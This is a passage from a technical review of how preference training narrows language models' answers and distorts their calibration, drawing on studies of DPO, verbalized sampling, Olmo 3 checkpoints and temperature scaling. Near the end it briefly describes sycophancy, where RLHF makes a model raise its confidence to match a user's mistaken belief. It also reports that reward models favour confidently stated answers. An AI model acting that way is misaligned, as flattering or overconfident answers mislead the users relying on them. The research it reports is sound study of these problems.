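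Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time, although only 60% of people prefer it. Raising $\beta$ to 1 in ordinary RLHF makes the model give A 93% of the time, because it stays close to the reference model. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 lowers this to 65%, much closer to the 60% of people who prefer A.

To test Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied answers from a DPO model is to raise its sampling temperature, which evens out the next-token probabilities. Soft Preference Learning balanced variety and quality better than this approach in all nine comparisons. High temperatures quickly turned the DPO model's text into nonsense.

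In maths, plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method beat it by 10%, presumably because varied attempts are more likely to include an approach that works. These experiments are good evidence that the objective affects diversity, since changing the entropy term changed the variety of the answers. However, the best results came from values of $\alpha$ below 1, so matching people's preferences exactly lowered quality.

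Another suggestion is that the penalty measures divergence in the wrong direction. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence, which they say concentrates a model on a few high-probability regions of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reasoning applies to distributions too simple to have several peaks, whereas a language model can represent many. They find that penalties in either direction can have an ideal solution with a single peak. The value of $\beta$, the sizes of the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction.

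Tuning $\beta$ is not a reliable way to keep several good answers. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 1.0, and another had a reward of 0.75 but was about seven times as probable under the reference model. The ideal solution favoured the first answer when $\beta$ was below about 0.13 and the second when it was above. The two were equally probable only at that threshold, which would be different for another pair of answers.

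### When good answers earn equal rewards

If two answers earn the same reward, the objective leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The earlier example about Australia's capital had three correct answers, with probabilities of 30%, 9% and 1%. Under a checker that rewards them equally, "Canberra" stays 30 times as probable as the full sentence at any value of $\beta$, so the objective neither narrows these answers further nor evens them out.

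GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by giving a bonus to good answers that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model's most probable good answer is $n$ times as probable as another good answer, the other answer gets a bonus of $\beta\ln n$. At $\beta=0.1$, the full sentence would get a bonus of $0.1\times\ln30$, or about 0.34, and all three answers would become equally probable. The bonus increased diversity without lowering quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

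The formula cannot explain every loss of variety under a right-or-wrong reward. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training with this reward often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. The ideal solution never makes a correct answer to a training problem less likely, so a fall in pass@k must come from imperfect training or from side effects on other problems.

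### Raters prefer familiar text

Human preferences may also favour whatever is most typical. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, this explains why answers narrow even when they are equally good. Psychologists have found that people like familiar, easily processed text, so Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\varepsilon$$

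where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the entropy weight above) measures the bias towards typical text. Putting this reward into the ideal solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

A reference model might give two equally funny jokes about coffee probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the more typical joke's probability rises to 69%. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, it rises to 92%. A weak preference for the familiar can thus determine which of two equally good answers the model usually gives.

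To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the answer. Two answers with the same correctness rating can also differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent bias may reflect real quality. The psychological explanation applies less directly to models such as Olmo 3, whose preference pairs involved no human choices, although a model acting as judge may have a similar bias.

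### Getting variety back with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer many times. With this method, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas.

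They followed the effect through the training of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, by asking it to continue poems. They measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between answers, as estimated by a separate model. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Instruction tuning removed more of the original variety, but DPO removed about half of what was left. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout, and after DPO it was still about two-thirds of the base model's level.

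Much of the variety was evidently hidden rather than erased. But a model that writes five poems in one reply has the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repetition more easily than across separate conversations. For jokes, most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of single jokes at 1.83, those from an ordinary list at 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling at 3.01.

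*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also finds a gap between what models can describe and what they do. When all the options should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls to a model returned the same one. In some cases the model favoured one option so strongly that no available temperature setting could have corrected it. The paper attributes the problem to instruction-following post-training but does not single out the preference step.

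### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

If the preference objective were the main cause, most of the narrowing should happen during preference fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They compared three versions:

- Think learns from long worked reasoning written by two other models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
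- Instruct starts from Think's instruction-tuned checkpoint and goes through the same three stages, with broader data and direct answers.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers and discarded any reasoning that came before them. They measured how much the answers varied in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

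| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruction tuning reduced variety more than DPO did in both Think and Instruct. The training data seem to explain much of this. Think learned to imitate just two models and kept 38% of the base model's variety. Further instruction tuning on broader data then recovered some of that loss, bringing Instruct to 62% before DPO, still 38% below the base model.

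DPO still removed more than a third of the variety Instruct had left, but only about a tenth of Think's. This difference may come from their starting points. The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so if nearly all the probability is already on one kind of answer, there is little left to concentrate. The two versions also used somewhat different preference pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

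RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, but it is not a fair comparison with preference fine-tuning, because it used no preference pairs and kept its variety partly by changing less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model considerably, since that stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

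The losses are easy to miss because the wording remained varied. In Think's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judges still preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, and a reader would have to see many of them to notice how similar they are.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, but variety did not return, and they conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem. That conclusion is too broad because it rests on one kind of change, and Zhang and colleagues recovered much of Tulu 3's variety with another, asking for a list.

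### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will also give less varied answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on the six tasks where answers could be checked. The table shows how much of the loss in variety remained.

| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
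|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, most of the apparent loss of variety came from removing errors. That result may depend on how variety is measured, because Think's correct solutions closely resembled one another when the programs' structure was compared. Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the method can't separate improvement from narrowing in the tasks where variety matters most.

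Real narrowing also limits how much a model gains from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. With 16 answers, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points in the base model but by only 0.4 points in Think, which had little room to improve and gave nearly identical answers. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy in every model because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

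### What instruction data can do on its own

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, give more evidence that instruction tuning narrows answers even without a preference objective. In their supervised training runs, models that fitted the example answers more closely wrote less varied text, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. Ordinary supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its data, and a typical instruction dataset covers far fewer topics and plots than the web.

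They also asked released base and chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories, then labelled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but generally less varied among the chat models. The developers had also trained these chat models on preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

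But supervised training can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two answers to the same prompt match, and compare the model's rate with the rate for people. If people split 60–40 between two answers, two random people agree 52% of the time. If a model gives one of those answers 98% of the time, two of its answers agree about 96% of the time, for a ratio of 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

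They tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. On a similar measure for programs the models wrote, both Gemma models showed too little variety and both Qwen models too much. Mode collapse is therefore common but not universal, even among post-trained models.

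Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models on real people's survey answers. A little training made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. A matching ratio does not prove that a model gives the same answers as people, because its answers could vary as much as people's but center on the wrong ones. This result also concerns supervised training, and Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data does not remove the narrowing built into preference objectives.

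### When ranking succeeds and writing fails

Preference training can also damage a model's writing in a way its objective doesn't reward. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to each of several thousand driving situations. On 600 unseen situations, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote its own text, it produced almost nothing but the meaningless token "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they tested with this ranking loss.

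The loss missed the problem because it depends only on differences between responses. Let $h$ be the model's final internal state and $W$ the output layer that turns it into a score for every token. If training adds the same vector $b$ to every state, the scores become

$$W(h+b)=Wh+Wb$$

The extra term $Wb$ raises the same tokens at every position. In the collapsed models, it lowered the log-probability of both good and bad responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the average gap between them by less than 3. This shift resembles the common one that Palit and colleagues found when old facts became inaccessible.

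Adding this shift to an untrained copy of the model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to zero. The model had therefore kept its ability to write normally, although any ordinary test of its output would have suggested that the ability was lost.

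Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gap each loss encourages between good and bad responses. Their ranking loss averages over tokens and keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 per token. DPO sums over the whole response, so its updates fade once the gap reaches about 0.3 per token. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent the collapse. SimPO, which encourages a gap of about 2.4, collapsed only when all of a base model's weights were trained for three times the usual amount.

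No sensible preference objective has repeating "textt" as its ideal solution, so this failure differs from the narrowing that the formula predicts. It also makes ranking accuracy a poor measure of success. Across 17 runs on a general preference dataset, the runs that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to produce answers that an independent reward model scored lower, with a correlation of −0.78.

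### What replay could change

If the formula is right about narrowing, replay on unrelated prompts doesn't change the ideal answers to the preference prompts. Replaying French text may preserve a model's French, but it doesn't change the odds between two jokes about coffee. InstructGPT's pretraining term could have preserved many abilities while the model's answers to ordinary requests kept narrowing. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so replay might preserve some variety in its answers, but the objective gives no reason to expect much.

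Replay could help if it used varied answers to the preference prompts themselves. Suppose developers sample such answers from the reference model and add a term that rewards the new model for keeping them probable:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]+\gamma\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on replay. In the example where 60% of people prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 lowers A's share from 98% to 83.5%, and setting it to 1 lowers it to 59%. Larger values move the share towards the reference model's 50%, not the 60% of people who prefer A. Replay also raises B's share when B is an insult or a mistake.

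The source of the replayed answers matters as much as their weight. Replaying samples from Olmo 3 Instruct just before DPO could at best keep variety at about 62% of the base model's level, and replaying samples from Think at the same stage could at best keep it at 38%. Ordinary instruction data, with one polished answer to each prompt, could narrow the model's answers further. Skobelev and colleagues' results suggest that answers from many different people would work better, at least for opinion questions.

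Springer and colleagues preserve variety without replay. They label each pretraining document with its topic, type and main characters, and train the model to write these labels before the text. During instruction tuning, the model learns how to answer given the labels but is not trained to produce the labels themselves, so its choice of subject stays close to what it learned in pretraining. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base version.

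*ECHO* suggests that developers can't judge replay by its visible results alone. Li and colleagues added a term that rewarded their model for keeping the preferred responses probable, much as replay does for old text. After three times the usual training, only 2% of the model's answers were degenerate. But on rejected responses, 71% of the probability that had moved away from the original model's choices still went to a single rare token.

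## Whether calibration is destroyed or only rescaled

Training that makes a model give the same answer nearly every time can also make it overconfident in that answer. Developers can correct the confidence scores with a simple formula if the model still assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, but no formula can separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same confidence after training.

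### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways:

- Token probability suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The confidence in "B" is the probability the model gives to "B", divided by the total it gives to all the listed letters.
- Semantic confidence suits open questions. Researchers sample many answers and group them by meaning. If 35 of 50 answers to the question about Australia's capital amount to "Canberra", whatever their wording, the semantic confidence is 70%.
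- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "9 out of 10".

On any of these measures, a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly on another. For instance, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its answer probabilities.

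### Calibration error and ranking

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $K$ answers by confidence into bins $b_1,\dots,b_M$ and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{K}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b_m)-\mathrm{conf}(b_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.25+0.4\times0.05=0.17$.

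A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores for the options by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this divides the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. At $T=2.5$, 95% becomes 76% and 60% becomes 54%, which cuts the ECE to about 0.04. The model still chooses the same answers, and its confidences stay in the same order.

The usual measure of that order is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example it is 0.58 both before and after the correction. A model that gave 64% confidence to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, since 64 of them are right, but an AUROC of 0.5. A low ECE therefore can't show that a model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its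 right ones.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of questions by confidence. At $T=2.5$, a question whose options have probabilities of 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% drops to 35% confidence, while one with 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% drops only to 42%. Such reversals usually have little effect, and temperature scaling adds no new information about which answers are right.

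### One temperature for RLHF models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, as long as the prompt listed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, so even a base model's calibration depends on the form of the question.

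Versions of these models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. That one temperature worked for all three suggests that RLHF had stretched the models' confidence by a similar amount on each. The experiment was brief, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

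*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern about preference training to GPT-4. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence generally matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU questions, and afterwards the match was much worse. That comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much the preference step contributed. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that even after temperature scaling, GPT-4's answer probabilities were less well calibrated than its stated confidence.

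Zhang and colleagues used a formula to explain why models repeat typical jokes. It also suggests when a temperature should restore the probabilities a model had before training. If two answers earn the same true reward, training only multiplies their log-odds by $\gamma$, which grows with raters' bias towards typical text. With $\gamma=2.5$, an answer at 60% rises to 73%, and a temperature of 2.5 brings it back to exactly 60%.

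Differences in reward are harder to undo, because training divides them by $\beta$ and adds them to the log-odds. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, if the reward model scores one of two options 0.1 higher for a reason unrelated to the truth, that option's log-odds rise by 1. A probability of 60% becomes 80%, and 40% becomes 64%. In the second case, the model switches its answer. If the favoured option varies unpredictably from question to question, no temperature can restore the original order.

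### Why next-token training produces calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated although nobody trains them to be. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60%, and raising the others in proportion, would cut the next-token loss on the answers by an average of about 0.02 per question. Because this adjustment is simple, long training should already have made it.

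A reward for correct answers works differently. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of the time, while a model that always gives the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. The reward alone therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty even though the evidence supports only 60%, and the KL penalty just limits how far the model goes.

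Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment to its confidence would lower its loss. They only partly prove the rest of the argument. It assumes that pretraining makes every easy improvement, and that the adjustment is easy only when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed across meanings.

They tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models were not, and these were usually overconfident.

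Base models also became miscalibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering, but in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it was only slightly more common than the others. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand.

The most useful comparison for preference fine-tuning follows Mistral-7B through three stages. The base model and the version after SFT were better calibrated than the version after SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Here the preference step did more damage than instruction tuning, whereas most of the earlier evidence on abilities showed the opposite.

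The theory explains the difference between stages, since SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. Nothing in the preference-training objective protects calibration, but the theory doesn't predict that preference training always damages it.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference-tuned models can also overstate their confidence, a problem that Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced to the reward model in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They asked models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models that had been through only SFT used a wide range of ratings, while their counterparts after PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

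To find out why, the researchers took answers from a preference dataset and added random confidence ratings. They then had reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. A model trained to maximize these scores therefore learns to express high confidence.

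Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the reward model further training, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8. The below-average answer would have gained 0.8 if the model had stated 10%.

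Both remedies reduced ECE without an overall loss of accuracy. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3 8B's ECE on GSM8K was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. But these methods teach the model to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly, even when those answers are wrong.

Compared with the SFT models, ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The lower AUROC means the models' stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it lost information and was not just inflated. The loss may be limited to the number the model writes. If a model used to rate one answer 6 and another 9, and now rates both 9, no correction to the ratings can separate them, but its internal activity might.

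### Three kinds of training on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, March 2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning (GRPO) and DPO on the same training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, for 1,600 steps with each method. On four of the seven tasks, the model chose between fixed labels, and its confidence was the probability of its choice. On the other three, it wrote an answer, and the researchers then asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" against "No" as its confidence. The table gives averages over all seven tasks.

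| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The averages only partly support this. ECE fell after all three kinds of training. For GRPO and DPO, they attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which closed some of the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC was about the same after GRPO as before.

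DPO lowered the average AUROC, but nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. Only about 6% of the model's GSM8K answers were wrong, so the AUROC there depends on relatively few mistakes. This is some evidence that DPO made the model worse at judging its own maths, but not that it damaged the ranking of answers in general.

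The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which the researchers blame for its overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers train an overconfident model further, not how much the first round of reinforcement learning harmed calibration. The newest models in any of the calibration comparisons here date from 2025, so it is still unclear whether Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier reinforcement learning applies to the current generation.

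SFT clearly improved the ranking, which temperature scaling could not have done on the "Yes" or "No" questions. It is less clear that SFT brought back lost information, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice in judging whether answers were correct. The model could have learned to judge answers from that data.

Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers to maths and trivia questions. Training on its own GSM8K solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. This resembles self-generated replay, but the researchers kept only correct answers, so the model also learned something new from the data.

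They then used the model's confidence to decide when to look up documents for a trivia question. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

But the two models did about equally well when they looked up similar numbers of questions. The original gained 7.9 points of accuracy by looking up 21.5% of them, and the SFT version gained 8.3 points by looking up 19.4%. The original's ordering of its least certain questions was already useful, so much of the practical benefit of SFT at that level came from spreading the confidences out, which makes a threshold easier to set.

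### The base model as a guide

Developers normally need questions with known answers to choose the best $T$ for temperature scaling. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a method, DACA, that works without them. DACA chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models agree. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer, and matching it tends to make the tuned model underconfident.

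Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the layer-by-layer predictions of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and its base version on MMLU questions. When the two models agreed on an answer, their predictions stayed similar through the layers, but post-training had inflated the tuned model's final confidence. When they disagreed, post-training had changed the model's decision, and the two models' predictions split sharply at one of the middle layers.

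The method uses both the questions on which the two models agree and those on which they disagree. When they disagree, it compares how their answers develop over the later layers, not their final confidence. It still produces a single temperature. The table gives ECE in percentage points on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No correction | DACA | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
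| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 |

Fitting the temperature with the right answers gave 1.5 for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen, so using the answers added little. These results are the best evidence for rescaling, because dividing by one number removed most of the error without changing any answer. They don't show that the tuned models rank their answers as well as the base models did, because ECE doesn't measure ranking.

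The method also depends on having a well-calibrated base model. Developers who release only the finished chat model leave everyone else without that guide.

### Retraining the model

Xiao and colleagues argue that training a model to favour one of two answers also makes it concentrate probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that letter is right. They fixed this with supervised training on 3,000 questions and their correct letters, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. The table compares this method with temperature scaling on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. Figures outside brackets are ECE on questions like those in the training data, and figures in brackets are ECE on a different test, ARC-Challenge.

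| Model | No correction | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 (0.121) | 0.113 (0.068) | 0.024 (0.069) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 (0.085) | 0.060 (0.022) | 0.038 (0.033) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 (0.133) | 0.067 (0.116) | 0.054 (0.023) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (0.132) | 0.080 (0.099) | 0.065 (0.042) |

Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling on familiar questions, most of all for Llama. On the new test, the two methods tied for Llama, temperature scaling won for Vicuna, and fine-tuning won for the other two models. But when ECE was computed over the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning on the familiar questions for every model.

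The ECE of 0.113 that remains after temperature scaling shows that DPO distorted Llama's confidence in a way that a single temperature can't correct. A more flexible correction might fix it. The remaining error isn't evidence of lost information, because developers could bring ECE close to zero for any model, even one whose confidence ranks its answers poorly, by replacing each confidence with the accuracy they had measured for answers at that level.

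The fine-tuned models largely kept their gains from preference training. Llama won 21.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval before the repair and 22.6% after. Its accuracy on the familiar questions also rose, from 62% to 64%.

A second version of the method also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. This raised Llama's accuracy on familiar questions to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, nearly four times that of the first version. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory that a model above some critical accuracy can no longer be perfectly calibrated. This limit may apply to fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply in general, because developers can always adjust a model's confidence in its chosen answer afterwards without changing the answer.

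### Merging with the base model

Model averaging can also repair calibration. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with their base versions. Before merging, the base models' ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was between 0.02 and 0.07, and the chat models' was between 0.33 and 0.66, although most of the chat models were about as accurate as their base versions.

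Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. The chat version was right 29.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.64, when complete certainty in every answer would have given about 0.70. These figures cover all of post-training, including instruction tuning, so they don't measure the damage from preference tuning alone.

Merging removed much of the error:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy: base, chat, merged | ECE: chat, merged |
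|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH), 90% chat model | 46.5%, 50.7%, 51.0% | 0.198, 0.074 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA), 70% chat model | 31.5%, 29.1%, 33.0% | 0.320, 0.065 |

The merged model was more accurate than either parent on both tests, so merging did more than rescale the chat model's confidence. Hu and colleagues chose these proportions after seeing the scores, which makes the method look better than it is, though they report that an even mix works well across tests. For the two largest Gemma 3 models, the best merge's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was more than four points higher than the chat model's.

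Harmon and colleagues had much less success with merging, but they used code and reasoning models rather than ordinary chat models. Unlike temperature scaling, merging can also increase toxicity. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rose as they moved towards the base model, so a developer who merges for better calibration has to test the model's safety again.

### When right and wrong answers tie

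The hardest cases are those where a model's confidence is at its maximum. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After a correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every test.

Yet any correction based only on confidence must treat all answers at 1.0 the same way. If 90% of them are right, it can relabel them all as 90% confident so that they add nothing to the ECE, but a user still can't tell which 10% are wrong. The answers may be tied only because the scores released by the model's developer are rounded, in which case the unrounded scores would still separate some of them.

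Sampling can produce ties in the same way. When all 50 sampled answers to a question agree, its semantic confidence is 100%, the same as for every other question with unanimous samples. Narrowing therefore destroys information that repeated sampling used to provide. This is partly why Karouzos and colleagues' Think model gained almost nothing from voting on GSM8K. Sampling at a higher temperature might break some of the ties if the model still gives the other answers different probabilities.

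A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Kadavath and colleagues' base models had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's, but a chat format marks who wrote what. Changing the prompt could reduce whatever overconfidence comes from this format.

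Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a different problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model becomes more confident in that answer, its confidence in a wrong answer may exceed its confidence in right ones. Temperature scaling would not correct that order, although removing the user's opinion from the prompt might.

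The evidence for rescaling is strongest for answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while the evidence for lost information is strongest for stated confidence. Researchers could test this more directly in the Mistral-7B lineage by measuring AUROC in the base model, after SFT and after DPO, using the same questions and all three kinds of confidence. If AUROC fell only after DPO, they could train a probe on each version's internal activity to predict which answers were right. A probe that worked as well after DPO as before would suggest that the model still had the information but no longer expressed it in its answers.

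## What replay preserves, and with which data

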